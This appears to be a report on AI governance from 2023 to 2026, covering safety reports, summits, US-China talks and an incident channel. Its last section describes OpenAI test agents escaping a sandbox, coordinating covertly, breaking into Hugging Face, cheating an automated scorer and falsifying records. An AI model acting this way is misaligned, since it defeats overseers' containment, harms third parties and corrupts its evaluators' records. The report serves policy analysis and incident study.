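AI developers also have more secrets to protect than reactor owners did. American reactors used a small number of known designs, so a visiting engineer would learn little that could hurt the owner. The National Commission expected trade secrets and antitrust law to make an INPO for the oil industry harder to create, and both problems apply to AI. According to the Los Angeles Times article, AI companies are unlikely to lend out their key employees. The article suggests hiring engineers who care about safety to do the reviews full time. They would also have to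 visit more often than INPO does, since a company can train and replace several models in two years.

The greatest difference may be that AI has no regulator like the NRC. American reactor operators need a federal licence, and Trout cites research suggesting that the threat of stricter rules helps to keep INPO effective. The Los Angeles Times article argues that the US government seems no longer able to make such a threat credibly. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body for AI (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). That body would have difficulty disciplining a company that preferred to leave.

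Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, which would make membership harder to refuse. Ideally, the developers would own the insurer together, and it could inspect them. Trout estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, so it would leave the worst disasters mostly uninsured.

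INPO is now struggling to attract new companies. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the new reactor companies come from Silicon Valley and have not yet built a reactor, so they have not seen INPO's benefits first-hand. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture strong.

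## Scientific reports and summits on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have tried to agree on the dangers of AI before a disaster, whereas American nuclear reactor operators agreed to inspect each other only after a meltdown. Since 2023, governments have backed several scientific assessments of those dangers and held four large summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The assessments and summits have produced many promises but no legally binding limits on AI.

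### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, the host, asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limits the task to summarising existing research, without policy recommendations. The Ozone Trends Panel, by contrast, reanalysed the original measurements. Bengio's team depends largely on what companies and researchers choose to publish, and companies have commercial reasons to keep important information secret.

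The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for the first edition. Each government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat seek consensus, but Bengio chooses the writers and has the final word on scope and wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view. The writers must explain where experts in the wider field disagree, and why.

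Governments therefore cannot block a finding they dislike, but they have not endorsed it either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead has governments approve its summaries line by line. This is slow, but a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence it has approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for a similar panel at the United Nations, in which governments could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority.

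Sceptics may also object to Bengio picking the writers, because he has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has called such fears "complete B.S." But the contributors to the 2026 edition include two well-known doubters from Princeton University, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser.

### What changed between the editions

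The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) appeared in January 2025. Bengio led 96 experts, who admitted that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". The report covered a wide range of harms, including bias, copyright infringement and loss of control over AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped bias, copyright, privacy and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. These are the risks on which rivals most need to cooperate, but also the ones with the least evidence.

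The findings had become more worrying in the intervening year. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. Models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers might miss dangerous capabilities. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

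The 2026 edition is cautious on other points. It concludes that existing systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control, and it finds no effect of AI on overall employment. This caution ought to make sceptics more willing to trust it, as with the Ozone Trends Panel.

A yearly report on AI dates quickly, however. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note about the results at the front. The team issued two interim updates in late 2025, but the 2026 edition still covers only evidence published before December 2025.

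### The government that left

The number of countries backing the International AI Safety Report fell from 30 for the first edition to 29 for the second, which the United States did not back. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on research priorities, describes the first edition as backed by 33 governments, but that figure includes the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The usual figure of 29 for the second edition does not include them.

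The panel still had 30 countries when an update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025, so the United States probably left in the few months before the February 2026 edition. Bengio said the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. The US government has not explained why. It left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, so a general dislike of international bodies seems a likelier reason than any particular finding in the report.

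American researchers still helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. China's government stayed on the panel, but no Chinese company appears among the reviewers. The 2025 reviewers included one, Zhipu.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour (AP, 2026). The American representative objected to who would assess AI, before the panel had produced any findings. She said that her country would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also accused the UN of exceeding its mandate, according to the United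 Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has two American and two Chinese members, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It published its first findings in July 2026 in its *Preliminary Report*, which warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

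The report covers more subjects than Bengio's other report, including human rights and child safety, but it leaves out military AI and makes no recommendations. Mila, Bengio's research institute, explains that the co-chairs wanted to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report is valuable mainly because experts from different countries agreed so quickly on several central issues.

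The panel's independence is in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. People who suspect that warnings about AI serve commercial interests can cite these reported ties as support.

In November 2026 a UN committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had drafted the text, the legal news agency RAPSI reported, and European governments that had voted for the panel in February may have objected to the sponsor or the wording, so the narrow vote does not show that support for the panel had collapsed.

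### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore chose an easier subject when it hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025 to discuss which safety research the world most needs. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) divide this research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once in use. They also look for "areas of mutual interest", where a developer loses little by sharing its results with competitors. Their examples include tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds for unacceptable risk and some methods of verification. They point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information.

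Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the document after a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors from 13 countries. They added a fourth area, preparing society for failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. New AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Models that anyone can download were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

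The Chinese contributors in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes. The 2026 contributors included employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It is encouraging that people from so many rival companies agree on what to study, but the document is explicitly not about policy and does not commit any of these companies to doing the research.

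The reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Where they agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped lead both Singapore meetings. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University advised on both editions of the Safety Report and sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee.

### What the summits bind anyone to do

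| Date | Document | Who has accepted it | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the summit, including the United States and China | Cooperate and build a shared scientific understanding of the risks |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu | Publish limits on acceptable risk, and hold back any model they cannot keep within them |
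| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Support inclusive and sustainable AI, with no substantial duties on safety |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents |
| Proposed for 2027 | Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Keep humans in control, disclose risks and incidents, and accept independent checks |
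| Proposed by November 2027 | UN framework | Nobody yet | Manage AI risks under independent oversight |

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding, because a company that kept them might have to abandon a profitable model. But each company sets its own limits and judges for itself whether it has stayed within them. The commitments have had some effect. Bengio and Clare's team counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into law.

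The companies had promised to publish their frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but the organisers included no follow-up in the programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The organisers also gave little attention to the new Safety Report. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American delegation objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental damage and a role for the UN, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not address national security enough.

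Participants at India's summit in February 2026 discussed the science again. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session at which Bengio discussed the new edition with Singapore's digital minister and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio had not expected a treaty, but in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* he argues that such meetings help governments coordinate informally.

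Countries including France and Canada signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Within a month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

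On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will seek support for it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments whose absence most weakens the Paris Call, so Britain will at least be asking them for support.

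### Preparation or deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can produce agreement. They argue that most efforts stop at transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint, and so may only document the deadlock. The United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models. The Safety Report's history supports this view, since the United States, which has the leading developers, withdrew its backing even though the evidence of danger grew stronger between the two editions.

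Bengio is more hopeful. He told Transformer that mounting evidence will bring countries together because each wants the others to follow rules. The ozone case offers some support, since governments moved from joint research to limits on CFCs in about two years. But they were already negotiating those limits through UNEP, and there have been no such negotiations for the AI reports to inform. Guterres's or Burnham's proposal could lead to some.

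Chinese and Western experts now seem to describe the dangers of AI in similar terms. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The study lists loss of control, deception and self-replication by AI among the catastrophic risks. It also calls for coordinated testing, verification and incident reporting, and finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. But it ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing, and describes the causes of a catastrophe as poorly understood. Zeng was also China's nominee to the Safety Report, so some of the shared vocabulary may have come from that report.

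Wilkinson and colleagues list disagreement over basic facts as one obstacle to cooperation. The reports seem to have reduced this disagreement among scientists, and negotiators could start from a common list of dangers. But a government can accept every finding and still keep racing because it expects its rival to cheat, and none of these reports offers evidence on whether a rival would. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but there is little evidence that the reports led to it.

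## The United States and China: from the Geneva talks to the incident channel

At talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open an incident channel, so that each could warn the other of a serious accident. Scientific reports seem to have contributed little to this change. Officials gave more credit to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from the public because of what it could do to computer networks.

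### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The idea of an emergency line is older than Mythos. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the United States and China needed one, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two leaders authorised the talks that opened in Geneva in 2024.

A large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated loss of control over AI as an academic problem and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, explains this by saying that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also says they were less preoccupied than the Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do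 any intellectual task a person can, so the most extreme dangers seemed to have little to do with how China was using AI.

Both explanations fit the worked example of two developers. In that example, a developer that thinks the danger is small will race whatever its rival does. The Americans had no demonstration that might have raised China's estimate of the danger, and the chip controls gave Beijing reason to think that Washington wanted to slow China down whether or not AI was dangerous.

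In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise, since neither government had much reason to give a computer that control. The agreement did not require either country to slow its AI development or admit inspectors, and outsiders cannot check whether either side is keeping it. Sullivan valued it as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but the team showed little interest.

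### Mythos as evidence

The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute provided some independent support for this view. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that in April Mythos had become the first model to beat a small test network run by the institute, though the network was weakly defended.

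*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, reports an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack harmed no one.

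Mythos was more persuasive than the arguments the Americans had taken to Geneva. Officials did not have to accept a theory about runaway AI to see the danger, because governments already deal with hacking. The damage could also cross borders, so neither government could assume that only the other would be harmed. Anthropic was holding back a product it could have sold, which made its warning harder to dismiss as advertising.

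But the model also showed how far ahead the American companies were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories were already complaining that they lacked computing power, and some had said they might never catch up. People in that position could conclude that such models are dangerous, or that China badly needs one.

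The reaction in Washington is easier to trace. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. They told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. Sullivan also said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks. The evidence that Mythos alarmed Beijing seems to come mainly from the American side.

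### Two summits and a suspension

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They planned a return visit to Washington in the autumn and promised to support each other as hosts of two international summits. The leaders therefore had several meetings ahead of them for reasons unrelated to AI. They also agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

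In June the United States briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. It did not need China's agreement to do this, but such a suspension does not affect the models that Chinese companies build.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An American who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe might still accept this argument, but it might also confirm Chinese officials' suspicions. Khrushchev similarly feared what nuclear inspectors would learn about Soviet weakness.

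Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. Officials there discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). By 24 September, China's commerce ministry had said that the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

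Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published the terms late that night, and China confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Most of the differences are in what each government added then and in November.

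| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| Topics for the next session | Testing before release, human control and incident alerts | No public list of these topics |
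| Military AI, after the November summit | No major military action without a human involved | AI must remain under human control, with no mention of military systems |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In a statement carried by the state broadcaster CCTV, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to call the technology artificial intelligence.

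Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue because they already lead the trade talks, as the commerce ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often and can speak for their presidents. But either government can also easily trade a safety promise for lower tariffs or better chips, or suspend the dialogue in a trade dispute. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues for separating AI safety from the economic contest for this reason.

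### November: human control and tighter chip rules

Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, told the same audience that joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable, etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026) reported.

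After the September summit, Bessent had also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Keeping such weapons from criminals and terrorists is probably the easier subject, because neither government would give up an advantage over the other.

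Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. As head of the Treasury, Bessent was therefore partly responsible for the latest restriction on Chinese AI while also being responsible for the American side of the AI dialogue. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November.

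Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, for an hour. China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI risks and left out the chip dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

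The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and did not want any major military operation to begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than the nuclear statement of 2024. But China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. For now, the agreement on military AI is best treated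 as Bessent's account of a conversation.

### Did the November session take place?

Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the two sides should talk about next, and proposed developers' duties before releasing a system as a topic. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), the Taiwanese news site udn gave the session's date as 27 November and described preparations for the agenda and participants.

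Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the session took place. They may have met quietly, but China's commerce ministry had publicised the September session almost at once. It also promptly reported the late November meeting in Beijing of a farm trade working group that came out of the same September negotiations, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026). The AI session was therefore probably delayed, or produced nothing the two sides wanted to publicise.

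### What the incident channel lacks

If an AI agent run by an American company escaped from a test and disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, the company would have to notice and tell its own government before Washington could warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

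Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the threshold was unclear, and outside experts have since suggested different thresholds. Triolo would probably include an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital case.

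During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If this had happened in China, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's broader threshold would give earlier notice, but it could also produce so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention.

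Someone also has to receive the warning, and Triolo suggests technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. As of 17 November 2026, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

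They also had not said what either side must do after an alert. The Chinese authorities in the example would want to know whether the agent was still active, how to shut it out and whether the Americans would help. EconoTimes quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, and the victim might have no quick way to check.

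The notification treaty that followed Chernobyl is much more precise than the AI channel about what governments must report and when. But its drafters had existing guidelines to work from, and other countries could detect the fallout for themselves, while the AI channel has neither advantage. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful in tense periods if the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

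### What Beijing seems to believe

Chinese official language has moved closer to the American warnings of 2024. In July 2026 Xi said that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

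An essay in a party journal is good evidence that such fears are respectable in Beijing, but it does not commit the government to anything. It also came out after the September agreement, so it cannot have caused that agreement. Figures from the research group Concordia AI, which Thorbecke cites, suggest an earlier shift among researchers. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI was roughly 60% higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, and almost all of that period came before Mythos. Company practice lags behind. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model they released over the previous year.

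Chinese suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment has persisted. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to hold back Chinese technology. In the same July remarks, Xi criticised countries that put their own security above that of others. China Daily supported dialogue in an editorial on 12 November but accused Washington of contradicting itself by proposing cooperation on AI while restricting exports. The rule on rented chips followed four days later and can only have strengthened that argument.

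Chinese experts have also supported safety measures while opposing a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several of them rejected recent calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for more caution, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accepted that AI had already begun to improve itself, but preferred continuous monitoring of models to a slowdown.

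These experts now treat loss of control as a practical problem, and they disagree about the remedy rather than the danger. An incident channel needs compulsory incident reports, which China could adopt without slowing down. Persuading China to accept pacing would be much harder. If everyone slows down, a country that is behind gives up its chance of catching up, so it is unlikely to agree unless it believes that the leader will slow down more.

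Analysts also disagree about whether China is racing the United States to AGI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, says that China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy while the United States pursues AGI. If so, China could reasonably ask why it should help to solve a problem that American companies are creating. Remler doubts that China is behind by choice. Sheehan notes that some Americans suspect China of hiding an AGI programme, though most people in the industry believe Beijing's stated priorities. Chinese companies are short of money and chips, so a secret programme on the American scale seems unlikely.

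### Doubts in Washington

Just before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Most of them believed that the winner of the race would take everything. In the worked example, this belief raises the payoff from racing alone, so the danger must be greater to make restraint worthwhile.

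Past dealings with China raise other doubts. American officials believe in hindsight that China got the better of them when it joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. According to the Los Angeles Times, China might again plead that it is behind and ask for concessions. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their output, and of stripping out safety measures in the process. It did not accuse the Chinese government, but Americans who believe the accusation will hesitate to share technical details of how they test and protect models.

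Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees dialogue as a useful way for both governments to understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would also start the dialogue with how each side sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

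Bessent told CNBC that America's best protection against foreign AI is for its own laboratories, which he called "our shield", to keep their lead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). This makes sense as a defence against Chinese hackers, but it does not help if an American laboratory loses control of its own system, the danger the Americans had raised in Geneva.

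If the race model by Roussel and colleagues is right, chip controls that widen the American lead would make a joint pause easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

Trump's position has been unclear. In September he agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its leadership. After Shenzhen, he said that both leaders wanted regulation. He has also opposed global rules, whereas China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Talks between the two governments may be the only arrangement that both will accept, even though neither regards the other as trustworthy.

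### Did Mythos cause the change?

The evidence that Mythos persuaded a government is strongest for the United States. The Trump administration had let the Biden administration's talks with China lapse, but within weeks of Mythos's appearance, Trump officials were trying to revive them and named the model as the reason. Nothing else in the record explains why officials who had wanted as few limits on AI as possible changed course so suddenly.

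Mythos seems to have hastened a change already under way in Beijing. Xi had seemed to favour an emergency channel in 2023, well before Mythos existed, and Chinese safety research was growing before April 2026. By September the two governments also had new reasons to talk, including a break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Mythos had shown what a model could do if someone misused it, but the break-in was an actual accident of the kind an incident channel is meant to handle.

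Better relations also mattered. The two presidents had already arranged their meetings, and Bessent and He could fit an AI dialogue into their trade negotiation. Without those meetings, alarm over Mythos might have led only to unilateral measures like the June suspension. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the AI dialogue continues, that will be better evidence that the two governments are worried about AI itself than any of the 2026 statements.

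## AI companies after the Hugging Face break-in: proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. American and Chinese officials had this example to consider when they agreed in September to warn each other of AI accidents. By the middle of that month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all publicly welcomed a proposal to slow down. By December their companies had promised to let outsiders check their safeguards, but had not agreed to limit how fast they improve their models.

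### The break-in

An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself. In July OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

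Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and nobody was hurt.

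*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Accounts that mention 700 agents and accounts that mention 1,200 are therefore both right. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

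Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, received over a thousand unedited transcripts and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed almost nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had got those answers. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, then joined it to help the other agents. A few refused. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsified entries, made to fool the scorer. Anyone checking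 a company's conduct from such records will have to allow for falsification.

### A warning shot or a badly run test?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last one before something worse.

A sceptic could reply that OpenAI simply ran a dangerous test carelessly, and OpenAI's own findings partly support this view. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the sceptic is right, the remedy is better containment, which a company can adopt without slowing down or consulting a rival.

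However, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. So better containment would help only if staff also recognised warnings and acted on them.

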